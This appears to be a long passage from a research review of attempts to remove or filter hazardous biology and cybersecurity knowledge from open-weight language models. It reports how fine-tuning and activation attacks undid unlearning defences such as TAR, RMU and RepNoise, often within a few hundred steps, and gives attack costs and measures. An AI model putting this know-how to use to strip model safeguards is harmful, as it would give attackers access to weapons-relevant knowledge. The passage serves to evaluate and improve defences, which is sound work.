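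The rewritten TAR paper softened its claim that tamper resistance is tractable, but only in the abstract. The September 2024 version had called it a "tractable problem" in the abstract, the analysis and the conclusion. The new abstract says only that progress "is possible", while the analysis still calls it a tractable problem on which researchers can make progress, and the conclusion still calls such progress tractable. The results support the weaker wording well, since TAR resisted many attacks that quickly undid RMU. But they do not show that further progress would lead to a defence that holds against an attacker who chooses the best method.

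Tamirisa and colleagues wrote in 2024 that TAR was not robust to LoRA fine-tuning, but in 2025 they used the vaguer phrase "varying robustness". The phrase fits the results across the three subjects, since LoRA attacks reached no more than 38% in chemical security and 36% in cybersecurity, while in biosecurity the two LoRA attacks were the most successful on the list. Tamirisa and colleagues also added a weakness to some unfamiliar training schedules, and still expected that later work could easily fix both weaknesses.

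The appendix contains a similar inconsistency. Tamirisa and colleagues wrote that resistance at 1,000 steps varies with the order of the training text. A few pages later, they kept the earlier account of an attack in which the attacker's error stayed high for all 1,000 steps, as evidence that TAR can generalise far beyond the 64 steps of its simulated attacks. Both can be true, because the second describes a single run, but a reader who saw only that run would overestimate how reliably TAR works.

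The revised paper cites the re-evaluation by Qi and colleagues. In it, Tamirisa and colleagues thank five of the re-evaluation's ten authors for discussions: Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei, Nicholas Carlini, Prateek Mittal and Peter Henderson. Qi and colleagues had already thanked members of the TAR and RepNoise teams for their comments.

The citation and the thanks do not show why the claims changed, but there is more direct evidence about the number of steps. Tamirisa and colleagues credit Qi and colleagues in the appendix with finding the variation at 1,000 steps, and they describe the 500-step results as their response after confirming it. They do not explain why they excluded jailbreaks or stated the average loss of general ability. The re-evaluation may have prompted those changes too, but so may the conference's reviewers, or Tamirisa and colleagues may have reconsidered on their own.

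Tamirisa and colleagues did not need to narrow their 2024 admission that attackers can eventually get around tamper resistance, and they left it in the appendix.

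## 2025: researchers restate the claim as one about cost

The revision of the TAR paper was part of a wider change. Between December 2024 and early 2026, researchers who built defences and those who broke them wrote less about hazardous knowledge having been removed and more about the effort needed to recover it. Some explicitly gave up the claim of removal, while others kept removal as the goal and reported that no method had achieved it.

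### A safe rated for fifteen minutes

Based on their re-evaluation of TAR and RepNoise, Qi and colleagues advised developers on what they can reasonably claim. They distinguished safety, which concerns average users who may accidentally weaken a safeguard while fine-tuning on ordinary data, from security, which concerns adversaries who set out to remove it.

A developer who claims security in general must test every kind of change an attacker could make to the weights, including pruning, which deletes some of them. A developer can instead name a limited attacker and test thoroughly against that attacker. Qi and colleagues compared this narrower claim to the certification of residential safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, not that nobody can open it.

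The comparison with safes works for the wording of a claim but less well for the protection. Fifteen minutes of resistance helps a safe's owner because a burglar works in someone else's building, where an alarm may bring the police. An attacker who has downloaded a model's weights works on a private copy, without interruption. A burglar also has to open each safe separately, whereas one person who removes a model's safeguard can publish the result for everyone. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

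Qi and colleagues asked developers to say whether a defence protects against harmless modifications, a limited set of attacks or any adversary. They said testers should then design attacks for that particular defence, repeat them with different random seeds and use several measures of harm and general ability. Their precedent was research on adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a model err. For a decade, researchers in that field published defences at leading conferences that failed under slightly different attacks. Qi and colleagues still thought a defence that only stops harmless fine-tuning from undoing safety training would be progress, provided its developers claimed no more than that.

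### What unlearning is good for

In January 2025, Barez and colleagues narrowed the claim in another way, arguing that unlearning is much better suited to deleting data than to controlling what a model can do. A person's record is an identifiable item, and removing its influence, even approximately, can help a company comply with privacy law. An ability such as finding security flaws depends on many pieces of knowledge, most of them harmless. A model that has lost one route for making a dangerous chemical might work out another from the chemistry it kept.

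That example is hypothetical, and most of the argument is conceptual. If the argument is right, a method could remove everything in its forget set without removing the danger. Unlearning could also weaken other safeguards, because a model that no longer understands a security flaw may fail to recognise and avoid similar ones.

Barez and colleagues wrote that existing unlearning methods "typically mask rather than eliminate capabilities". They kept a strict standard, that nobody should be able to recover the forgotten knowledge, instead of restating the claim as one about attackers' costs. They concluded that unlearning could be only one part of a safety programme, and recommended finding specific uses for it in data removal and developing other ways to control capabilities.

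### Undone within sixteen steps

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared eight unlearning methods under the same attacks. They followed the engineering principle that a safety-critical structure should withstand more stress in testing than anyone expects in use. For language models, they used tampering as the extra stress, even where the developer might plan to keep the weights private.

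All the models started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Che and colleagues applied each method to hazardous biology text and saved the model at eight points along the way. They added the corrected TAR model that Tamirisa and colleagues had released, for a total of 65 models, and attacked each one in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and six tampered with the model by disturbing its activations, deleting weights or fine-tuning it. The fine-tuning attacks used biology papers or Wikipedia text, with at most 128 examples and 16 steps.

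To compare methods that damaged the model to different degrees, they calculated

unlearning score = (fall in WMDP accuracy − fall in general ability) ÷ (original WMDP accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

A perfect method scores 1 and an untouched model scores 0. Half of the general-ability figure comes from MT-Bench, in which another language model grades written answers out of ten, and the rest from MMLU and a second exam-style test. TAR lowered WMDP accuracy by 42 points, from 70% to 28%, but also lowered general ability by 38 points, so its score was (42 − 38) ÷ 45, or about 0.09.

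The table shows the best version of each method by this score. Accuracy is in per cent on the WMDP biosecurity questions.

| Method | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 | 0.17 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 | 0.84 |
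| RMU with adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 7.1 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 | 0.78 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 | 0.95 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 | 0.09 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31 | 32 | 64 | 7.8 | 0.85 |

A developer who tested only prompts would have thought several of these methods nearly perfect. The best prompt attack raised the RepNoise model's accuracy by one point, while the best tampering attack raised it by 36. For six of the eight methods, a single fine-tuning step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points. A model that lacked the knowledge could not have learned nearly that much from one small update.

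TAR was the exception, since only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised its accuracy by more than 10 points. But Che and colleagues called its robustness "unremarkable" because the model could barely write. Sixteen fine-tuning steps is also a very light test of a method meant to withstand hundreds.

On 64 of the 65 models, the stronger of two kinds of fine-tuning attack did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then ran its own prompt attack, which it kept secret from the other researchers, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 models. Even if a model is closed, its provider could therefore use tampering to estimate how badly it might fail against prompts that nobody has invented yet. These results come from one base model, and others may behave differently.

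The authors included Domenic Rosati and Rohit Gandikota, who had led the work on two of the methods that failed, RepNoise and ELM respectively. Che and colleagues' headline result, that fine-tuning can "easily" undo leading methods within 16 steps, describes how much fine-tuning an attacker needs, though they didn't propose restating the claim in those terms.

### Leaving fine-tuning out, or counting its steps

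Some researchers responded by making no promises about fine-tuning. Lev McKinney, another member of Che's team, led work on K-FADE, a new unlearning method. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) describe unlearning in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* as modifying a model so that it does not "readily" produce unwanted outputs. Their main goals are to make the forget set's text less likely (output suppression) and to change everything else as little as possible (specificity).

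K-FADE changes the weights by

new weights = old weights + η · G⁻¹ · g

Here g is the direction that most quickly makes the forget set less likely, and η sets the size of the change. G is a matrix that measures how strongly each change to the weights would alter the model's outputs on the retain set. Multiplying g by the inverse of G shrinks the changes that would alter those outputs most. Suppose a model has two weights, g is (1, 1), and outputs on the retain set are 100 times as sensitive to the first weight as to the second. Gradient ascent would move both weights equally, while K-FADE would move the first 1/100 as far as the second. For a real model, G is far too large to store, so McKinney and colleagues approximate it.

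Eight such updates lowered Zephyr-7B's biosecurity accuracy from 64.3% to 30.1% and its MMLU accuracy from 58.4% to 57.2%. By McKinney and colleagues' measure, K-FADE altered the model's replies to ordinary instructions a little over half as much as RMU did. They then fine-tuned the model for 200 steps, which restored nearly all its biosecurity accuracy. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text was enough to restore the accuracy of models treated with RMU and ELM. The K-FADE model resisted Wikipedia text better, but fine-tuning on biology papers restored its accuracy. McKinney and colleagues wrote that their work "does not claim fine-tuning attack resistance" and that the method is not an effective defence once attackers have the weights.

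A company that keeps its model's weights can still use K-FADE by saving the difference between the unlearned model and the original, and adding it back after each customer's fine-tuning job. This lowered biosecurity accuracy again even in models fine-tuned directly on hazardous text. Li and colleagues had proposed in 2024 that providers should unlearn after every such job, and K-FADE lets them do so without repeating the calculation. The name still refers to removal, since its last two letters stand for "Distribution Erasure".

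*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) still includes fine-tuning in its claim, but describes the goal as increasing the number of training steps an attacker needs, without degrading the model. It also reports relearning tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at five intensities. At four of them, the RepNoise model returned to between 62% and 65% on the biosecurity questions after about 30 to 40 steps, and the TAR model reached 61% to 64% after about 65 to 125. Under the gentlest attack, RepNoise was at 47% and TAR at 31% after 510 steps.

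At the four higher intensities, TAR made the attacker do roughly two to three times as much work as RepNoise did. Like Qi and colleagues, Rosati and colleagues limit their hopes by separating accidental misuse from deliberate attack. They recommend slowing down training mainly as a defence against accidental misuse, because an attacker with enough knowledge can undo a broad class of such defences, including theirs.

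### Clarification or retreat?

The new wording might have been a clarification of what researchers had always meant or a retreat from claims that had failed. None of the researchers cited so far argues outright for either reading, so the evidence for each has to come from their papers.

The 2025 wording can be read as a clarification that brought the headlines into line with limits that researchers had already accepted. Henderson and colleagues' 2023 paper on self-destructing models, published before WMDP existed, was subtitled "Increasing the costs of harmful dual uses of foundation models". Barez and colleagues note that early work on unlearning in image models often measured how long relearning took. Li and colleagues acknowledged in the WMDP paper that attackers could put knowledge back into a public model, and Tamirisa and colleagues assumed from the start that TAR's attacker had a limited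 budget.

But those admissions don't cover what the tests found. Li and colleagues conceded that someone could teach a model the subject again, but not that the knowledge had remained in the model all along, as the experiments of 2024 showed. The limits that TAR's first version placed on the attacker don't explain its revision either, because Qi and colleagues broke the defence within the step budget which that version had named.

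The strongest case for narrowing the claims is RepNoise. Rosati and colleagues had written that it removes information about harmful representations "such that it is difficult to recover them during fine-tuning". The claim of removal is arguably defensible, because they defined information in terms of the model's activations, not its weights. But the prediction that recovery would be difficult failed when fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples brought back most of the harmful behaviour. Qi and colleagues concluded that researchers should be cautious about the words "forgetting" and "unlearning", because defences "may be doing something entirely different".

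Readers also had little help in noticing the change. Rosati and colleagues retitled the RepNoise paper in October 2024, dropping the word "prevent". Four months later, Che and colleagues, including Rosati, still cited it as "Representation noising effectively prevents harmful fine-tuning on LLMs". *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) cites it under the later title, so someone who knows the work only from citations could meet either claim. Tamirisa and colleagues explained the shorter attacks on TAR in an appendix, but the abstract gave a smaller number without explanation. Researchers often revise preprints without listing the corrections, so this is not evidence that anyone meant to hide them. But it gave a policymaker who had read the 2024 abstract no reason to check it again.

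*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) weakens the charge that researchers retreated. It points out that a recovery attack may add new information to the model, so its success doesn't necessarily show that unlearning failed. If attacks often did this, the tests refuted fewer removal claims than researchers thought. The objection applies to experiments that retrain a model on hazardous text and, to some extent, to the attack that used TAR's retain set, but not to Łucki and colleagues' attacks without training or Deeb and Roger's test with independent facts.

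Whether the restatement was a clarification or a correction therefore depends on the paper. Returning to the older, general idea of raising attackers' costs was a clarification. The claims that RMU and RepNoise had removed something were factual and did not hold up, so they had to be corrected. TAR's revision also corrected a claim, about how much training the defence could withstand.

### A cost claim can fail too

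On a third view, the choice between those two labels matters less, because a cost claim needs its own evidence and doesn't become true when the removal claim fails. Qi and colleagues apply this view to limited threat models, where they think a defence should still be tested with strong attacks designed against it. They also observe that a defence can raise attackers' average costs without improving worst-case security.

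Łucki and colleagues had found that ten passages of general biology undid RMU slightly more fully than they undid ordinary refusal training. This weakens even the narrower claim that RMU made misuse harder without removing the knowledge. A defender who reports only that some attacks failed hasn't measured how hard misuse is, because that depends on the easiest attack that works.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* why that measurement is hard. They argue that security research on language models poses problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older work on image classifiers. Researchers studying image classifiers could limit an attacker to small changes in an image's pixels and compare defences under the same limit. An attacker with a language model's weights can change both the input and the model, and doesn't have to preserve the model's general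 abilities as long as the model reveals the dangerous information. Testers must search a space that often has a thousand times as many dimensions and make more training choices, so an attack may fail because the tester made a mistake and not because the defence is strong.

One step can process a few texts or many, so a limit of 500 steps can allow very different amounts of data and computing, and is not equivalent to the pixel limit. Casper and colleagues list tokens (the fragments of text a model processes), steps, computing and effort as competing measures, and say that existing test kits haven't settled which to use. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, adds that no standard benchmark tests unlearned models against attackers who adapt to the method and have full access to the model. Existing results therefore cannot certify robustness against a determined attacker.

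Casper and colleagues note that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers test these defences, the best hold for only around several hundred steps, and ordinary unlearning fails within dozens. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone can build in enough resistance to be a meaningful barrier, or whether the difficulty of obtaining training data would hold attackers back. Peter Henderson, who in 2022 had proposed raising attackers' costs, and Dan Hendrycks, one of the researchers behind WMDP, were among those who signed this assessment in March 2026.

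## August 2025: keeping the knowledge out of training instead of removing it

Most of the unlearning methods that researchers had tested hid hazardous knowledge without removing it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues' 2023 remark that fine-tuning usually adds only a "wrapper" around the abilities a model already has. If that is right, a developer can either change the weights far more drastically than ordinary unlearning does, or keep the hazardous text out of pretraining so that there is no hazardous knowledge to remove.

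Li and colleagues had objected to filtering training data because users could put the knowledge back by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also undid unlearning, so this was no longer a reason to prefer unlearning. Nobody had yet measured how long an attacker would need to teach hazardous biology to a model of several billion weights that had never seen it. Between May and August 2025, three groups published work on this problem, each using a model trained without the unwanted data as a baseline.

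### Moving the weights further

*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) studied image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch. The models learned to sort 50,000 small pictures into classes such as "airplane". In the main experiment, the forget set was 500 unusual airplane pictures, which a model tends to label correctly only if it has trained on them. A classifier trained without those pictures got just under half of them right.

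Several unlearning methods brought accuracy on the forget set down to about the same level. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned classifiers on the retain set alone, which contained none of the 500 pictures, and accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100%. The classifier trained without those pictures stayed at about 50% after the same fine-tuning, so the unlearned classifiers could not have learned the answers from the retain set. Applying TAR to the unlearned classifiers added no resistance.

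Siddiqui and colleagues found that the methods most vulnerable to relearning had moved the weights least. They measured this distance as the length of the total change, so if one weight changes by 3 and another by 4, the distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5. They then designed methods that increase the distance. One adds random noise to every weight and repairs the damage by fine-tuning on the retain set, and another rewards the model during training for moving away from its original weights. Both resisted relearning much better than earlier methods, but the most resistant classifiers were the least accurate on new pictures.

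The title's claim of deletion is better supported than most because Siddiqui and colleagues could compare their results with a model that never saw the pictures. But a memorised label for one picture is a much simpler target than knowledge of virology, which a model learns from thousands of overlapping texts.

In language models, how far unlearning moves the weights is a poorer guide to whether the model will resist relearning. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (*Distance Is Not Enough*, 2026) point out that noise strong enough to wreck a model also moves its weights a long way. They tested small Llama models that had unlearned TOFU's fictional authors. In the smaller one, RMU and NPO moved the weights almost the same distance (0.77 and 0.75), but relearning attacks raised the score for recovering forgotten answers by 0.42 after RMU and only 0.12 after NPO. Across 30 unlearned models that still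 worked, the rank correlation between distance and the amount recovered was −0.36, where −1 would mean that greater distance always went with less recovery. Their own measure assesses whether the changes fall on weights that matter for the forgotten data and spare those that matter for everything else. Its correlation with the amount recovered was −0.78.

Chen and colleagues also built a method on this principle that deletes the selected weights. It lowered the cybersecurity score of Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open-weight model, from 58.3% to 42.9%. Fine-tuning on retain data left the score at 41.7%, whereas it raised the score of an RMU version of the model from 47.9% to 55.2%. Deleting the weights also lowered MMLU accuracy from 78.8% to 66.8%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their reasoning is weaker when the attacker has hazardous text, and this test did not include such an attacker.

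### A fresh student for an unlearned teacher

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). Developers already use distillation to make smaller, cheaper models.

Lee and colleagues began with an experiment that treated Korean as the unwanted knowledge. They trained one model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and another of the same size on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one on text in both languages, until their outputs were nearly identical. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model learned the language much faster than the English-only one. A third model, which started from random weights and was also trained to imitate the English-only one, learned Korean about as slowly as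 the English-only model did.

Two models can therefore behave alike but differ greatly in how quickly they recover knowledge. This is a serious problem for any claim of removal based on a model's answers, because here even near-perfect agreement with a model that had never learned Korean did not mean the Korean was gone.

A real developer has no such clean teacher, so Lee and colleagues instead used models treated with ordinary unlearning methods, including RMU. Students that started from random weights resisted relearning much better than their teachers did, and some were nearly as resistant as a model trained on filtered data. Results were weaker when the teacher was poor. In a similar experiment on arithmetic, RMU had damaged the skills it was supposed to preserve, and the student trained from that model was less resistant than the others.

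Training a student from random weights costs about as much as pretraining. To save computing, Lee and colleagues erased the unlearned model only partly before training it to imitate its own earlier outputs. They called this method UNDO. The student's starting weights are

starting weights = (1 − α) · unlearned weights + α · β · random noise

The student starts as a copy of the teacher when α is 0, and from random weights when α and β are both 1. For example, if a weight is 2.0, α is 0.6, β is 0.1 and the noise value is 1.5, the new weight is 0.4 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.89. Higher values of α made the student more resistant, but repairing it took more training.

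In the Korean and arithmetic experiments, the strongest setting matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% as much computing. Developers also needed to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data as wanted or unwanted, whereas perfect filtering requires a decision about every document.

The WMDP results were less impressive. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, shrinking each weight by a quarter and adding no noise. This made the model more resistant across seven kinds of fine-tuning attack in both biosecurity and cybersecurity, but its MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off between the two. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the student too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining data. They did not show that the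 method keeps its advantage on a large model with enough training.

### How Deep Ignorance filtered its data

O'Brien and colleagues, most of them at the research group EleutherAI or the UK AI Security Institute, trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch instead of using unlearning. They trained some on ordinary data and some on data without the hazardous biology.

Their filter has two stages. The first is a text search for 6,178 specialist terms, which a language model extracted from 15,231 papers in WMDP's biosecurity forget set. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on 198,184 documents reads the rest and discards those it rates as hazardous. Even when O'Brien and colleagues ran both stages on all the data, filtering used only 0.83% as much computing as training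 the model.

Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers and question-answer material. The "strong" filter discarded every document the word list flagged, about 8% in the first phase and 9% in the second. The "weak" filter did the same in the first phase but used the classifier in the second, where it removed about 5%.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that WMDP overstates models' knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biosecurity questions. Three other language models correctly answered 405 of the questions from the options alone, so the researchers dropped these, leaving a harder set of 868. In another version, with 1,076 questions, the model is never shown the options side by side, and the tester checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability. The table shows accuracy in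 per cent. Guessing scores about 25% on all three versions of WMDP.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biosecurity, all questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| WMDP biosecurity, without guessable questions | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP biosecurity, options not shown | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

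Filtering hardly changed the models' general ability. On the version of the test without answer options, the strong filter reduced the model's score to chance. On the 868 harder questions, the two filters removed only 42% and 50% of the unfiltered model's margin above chance. Some of the remaining margin may come from skill at multiple-choice tests, but the scores do not show that the models know nothing about the subject.

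The filter also suited the test better than a developer could expect in practice, because its word list came from the same collection of papers used to write the WMDP questions.

### Ten thousand steps

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method trains a model so that hazardous text produces activations unrelated to the original ones. Che and colleagues had tested it under the name representation rerouting, and it had the highest unlearning score in their tests. Before any tampering, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse when the model did not see the options. O'Brien and colleagues left out TAR because it took a lot of compute and earlier tests had found that it damaged fluency.

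O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the WMDP forget set for up to 10,000 steps (305 million tokens), which took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. The filtered models resisted this much better than the circuit-breaking models, and they estimated a more than tenfold improvement over safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Resistance to Wikipedia text is weak evidence by itself, but it is stronger here because the filtered models also resisted text about the target subject.

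Attacks on the activations were the exception. They worked surprisingly well against the filtered models on multiple-choice questions, but only when the model could see the options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that these attacks taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

The first version of *Deep Ignorance* already limited its claim, reporting "substantial resistance" to fine-tuning on up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Tamirisa and colleagues, by contrast, had written that attackers "cannot" remove TAR's safeguards. Other researchers challenged *Deep Ignorance* in October 2026, but its stated limits gave them a specific claim to dispute.

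Even so, the bound is less exact than it looks. O'Brien and colleagues ran four versions of the attack, two of them with LoRA, and reported the mean and spread rather than the worst case. The word "substantial" also doesn't specify a score below which the defence counts as having held.

O'Brien and colleagues ask in their discussion whether 10,000 steps is enough and concede that it "is not a very large amount". The 305 million tokens are about 1/1,800 of the text each model was trained on. Someone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost. O'Brien and colleagues think that getting good data may be the real obstacle, since WMDP was expensive to create and truly dangerous material could be harder to collect. They did not test this, and an attacker may not need data of that quality.

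### When the user supplies the facts

Filtering does not stop a model from using hazardous information that someone gives it. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 difficult questions from the abstracts of biology papers in the forget set. The filtered models did well on these questions when the prompt included the abstract, but models with circuit breaking did not. Combining circuit breaking with filtering also gave better protection against attacks on the activations and against prompts containing sample questions and answers. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

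O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can find the relevant text can read it without a model's help. This is fair for a single fact in an abstract, but less convincing if the model can combine many documents or explain them to a non-expert. The test did not measure whether the model could do either.

They also tried to strengthen the filtered models by adding deliberately false biology to the final phase of training, but this often raised WMDP scores instead of lowering them. They attribute this to text resembling biology helping the models exploit patterns in the questions, which is another reason to treat small differences in WMDP accuracy with caution.

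### Cost, errors and lost biology

Filtering is cheap only for a developer who is about to pretrain a model anyway. Deeb and Roger had called it impractical to filter the data and pretrain again, and although O'Brien and colleagues' filter is cheap, a developer with a finished model must still pay to train a new one. The computing contract for the pretraining runs in *Deep Ignorance* came to $476,000, for models that performed well below others their size. Distilling an unlearned model instead saves 20% to 40%, but the bill for a leading model would still be very large. Mistakes are also expensive because, as Casper and colleagues note, a developer may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run.

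The filter also made many mistakes. On a test set that included web pages, the word list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Even the more careful classifier discarded a news story about oil prices during the Covid pandemic, an article on a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, and they regard improving precision as an ordinary engineering problem. They did not measure how many hazardous documents the filter missed in the actual training data, and they trained the classifier only on English text.

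The loss of useful biology is harder to fix with a better classifier. The discarded documents were often papers on medicine, public health and virology, including one on the causes of Crohn's disease. An encyclopedia article on combining antibiotics was also discarded. Vaccine researchers need some of the same knowledge as people who would misuse it, and losing it would barely change a model's scores on broad general tests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running a closed model could give trusted users access to a database of the missing material, since filtered models can use information in the prompt. An attacker with an open-weight model can also put such material in the prompt.

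Results from a 6.9-billion-weight model may also not apply to much larger ones. A bigger model learns more from each document, so a few that slip past the filter could matter more, and it may be better at working out hazardous facts from harmless ones. Casper and colleagues, two of whom also led *Deep Ignorance*, say it is unclear whether larger models need stricter filtering. They cite OpenAI's report that filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, but developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to explain why the results differ.

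Filtering seems to work best on large bodies of precise scientific knowledge, and poorly on narrow scientific topics or on tendencies such as writing abusive text. O'Brien and colleagues tested the effect on abusive text using 1.7-billion-weight models that another team had trained with and without toxic material. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning, and it was considerably easier to manipulate with prompts containing examples of harmful answers. Cybersecurity could be another difficult case, because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge.

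## What a cost claim says, and whether it can be proved

O'Brien and colleagues reported that their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. The experiment showed that four particular attacks of that length did little to restore the knowledge. It did not show that an attacker needs more than 10,000 steps, because anyone who has the weights can try other attacks.

### The cheapest attack that works

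A cost claim is about a minimum. It needs a set of attacks, a unit of cost and a standard for success, for example that the model answers at least 60% of the WMDP biosecurity questions correctly and keeps most of its general ability. Then

minimum attack cost = the lowest cost of any attack in the set that meets the standard

A successful attack puts an upper bound on the cost of the cheapest attack that works, and later experiments can only lower that bound. A failed attack shows only that this attack does not work at the length tested. A lower bound has to hold for every attack the claim covers, including those nobody has run. Testing can establish one if the claim covers only the attacks the developer tried, but not if it covers everything a skilled person could do with the weights.

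Suppose a developer runs five attacks of 1,000 steps each on a protected model, and all five fail. The minimum cost across those five attacks is above 1,000 steps. An outsider then tries a sixth attack, which succeeds after 50 steps. The minimum across all six is now 50 steps, and adding more attacks can only lower it or leave it unchanged. The five failures are still accurate results, but an attacker will use the sixth method.

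Now suppose the best known attack on the same model without the safeguard takes 25 steps, so the safeguard seems to double the cost. This ratio is less reliable than either number, because both are upper bounds. Finding a 5-step attack on the unprotected model would raise the ratio to ten, while finding a 25-step attack on the protected model would instead lower it to one. The comparison is fair only if testers search equally hard for attacks on both models.

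Real results can change just as abruptly. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (February 2026), Rosati and colleagues attacked O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model and counted the steps needed to pass 60% on the biosecurity questions. The model had reached only 47.6% after 510 steps at one intensity, but it passed 60% after about 126 steps at a higher one. An unprotected Llama-3.1-8B, a different and more capable model, needed about 10 steps at the higher intensity.

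The 126 steps do not refute the 10,000-step result outright, since O'Brien and colleagues never named a score at which their defence would count as broken. But a model's surviving an attack at one intensity is clearly little evidence that it would survive at another. O'Brien and colleagues had acknowledged that tests like theirs "can only offer a lower bound" on a model's worst behaviour. A lower bound on the harm an attacker can bring out is also an upper bound on the cost of bringing it out. They also thought other attacks would probably work better than their own.

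### From steps to tokens to a share of pretraining

Converting steps into tokens shows how large an attack was. O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000-step attack used 30,500 tokens per step, for a total of 305 million tokens, or about 0.055% of the 550 billion used in pretraining. At the same rate, the successful 50-step attack in the invented example would use about 1.5 million tokens, or 0.0003% of pretraining.

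Measuring an attack as a share of pretraining is useful because the scale has a natural end. Henderson and colleagues had defined complete success as making the attacker prefer to start from scratch, which would take roughly 100% of pretraining. A test that stops at 0.055% covers very little of that range.

Step and token counts don't include the cost of finding the text. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, the computing for the 10,000-step attack would cost about $100. O'Brien and colleagues think that data may be the real obstacle, and suggest that collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars. They add that nobody understands well how the effort spent on a dataset affects an attack's success. If they are right about the price, a cost claim stated in steps leaves out most of what the attacker spends.

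In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi measured cost in a way that avoids several of these problems. They trained models of up to about 1 billion weights on filtered text and, at regular intervals during pretraining, added a step of gradient ascent on some of the documents that the filter had removed. Medicine stood in for hazardous knowledge. They defined cost as the number of tokens of medical papers an attacker must train the model on before it predicts unseen medical papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data does. For each model, they tried several training settings and reported the lowest token count.

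For the largest model, attackers needed 0.10 million tokens to overcome filtering alone and 2.09 million, about 20 times as many, to overcome filtering with gradient ascent. For the smallest model, with 113 million weights, they needed only three times as many. Applying RMU to the largest filtered model after pretraining raised the number of tokens needed to only 0.15 million. The method had little effect on the models' general ability, though it somewhat reduced their ability in biology, the subject closest to medicine.

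This cost claim is better defined than most, with a stated standard, a unit, a baseline and a search for the fastest attack. But it still compares two upper bounds, and the search covered only training settings. The absolute cost is also low, since 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining, which used about 20 tokens per weight, or roughly 20.6 billion in all.

### Making the weights hard to train

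Only a proof could cover attacks that nobody has run. Proofs that a model has lost a skill exist for very small networks. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) provides some, but only for skills with exactly checkable answers, such as modular arithmetic. These proofs also don't establish how much effort an attacker would need to recover the skill.

Domenic Rosati, who had led the work on RepNoise, and his colleagues tried instead to control the speed of fine-tuning mathematically. *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation* (Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, 2025) described a lock meant to make training too slow and unstable to succeed on any task, including harmless ones. The paper compared the lock to digital rights management, the copy protection on films and music, which relies partly on laws against breaking it.

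The February 2026 paper develops the theory. Fine-tuning moves the weights downhill on a surface whose height is the model's error. Where the surface curves sharply, a large step overshoots the bottom of the valley and makes the error worse, so the attacker must take small steps. The paper uses standard results that link the number of steps to the curvature. For the best method that relies only on slopes, on a surface shaped like a bowl, the formula is

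steps ≥ √(2 · L · D² ÷ ε) − 1

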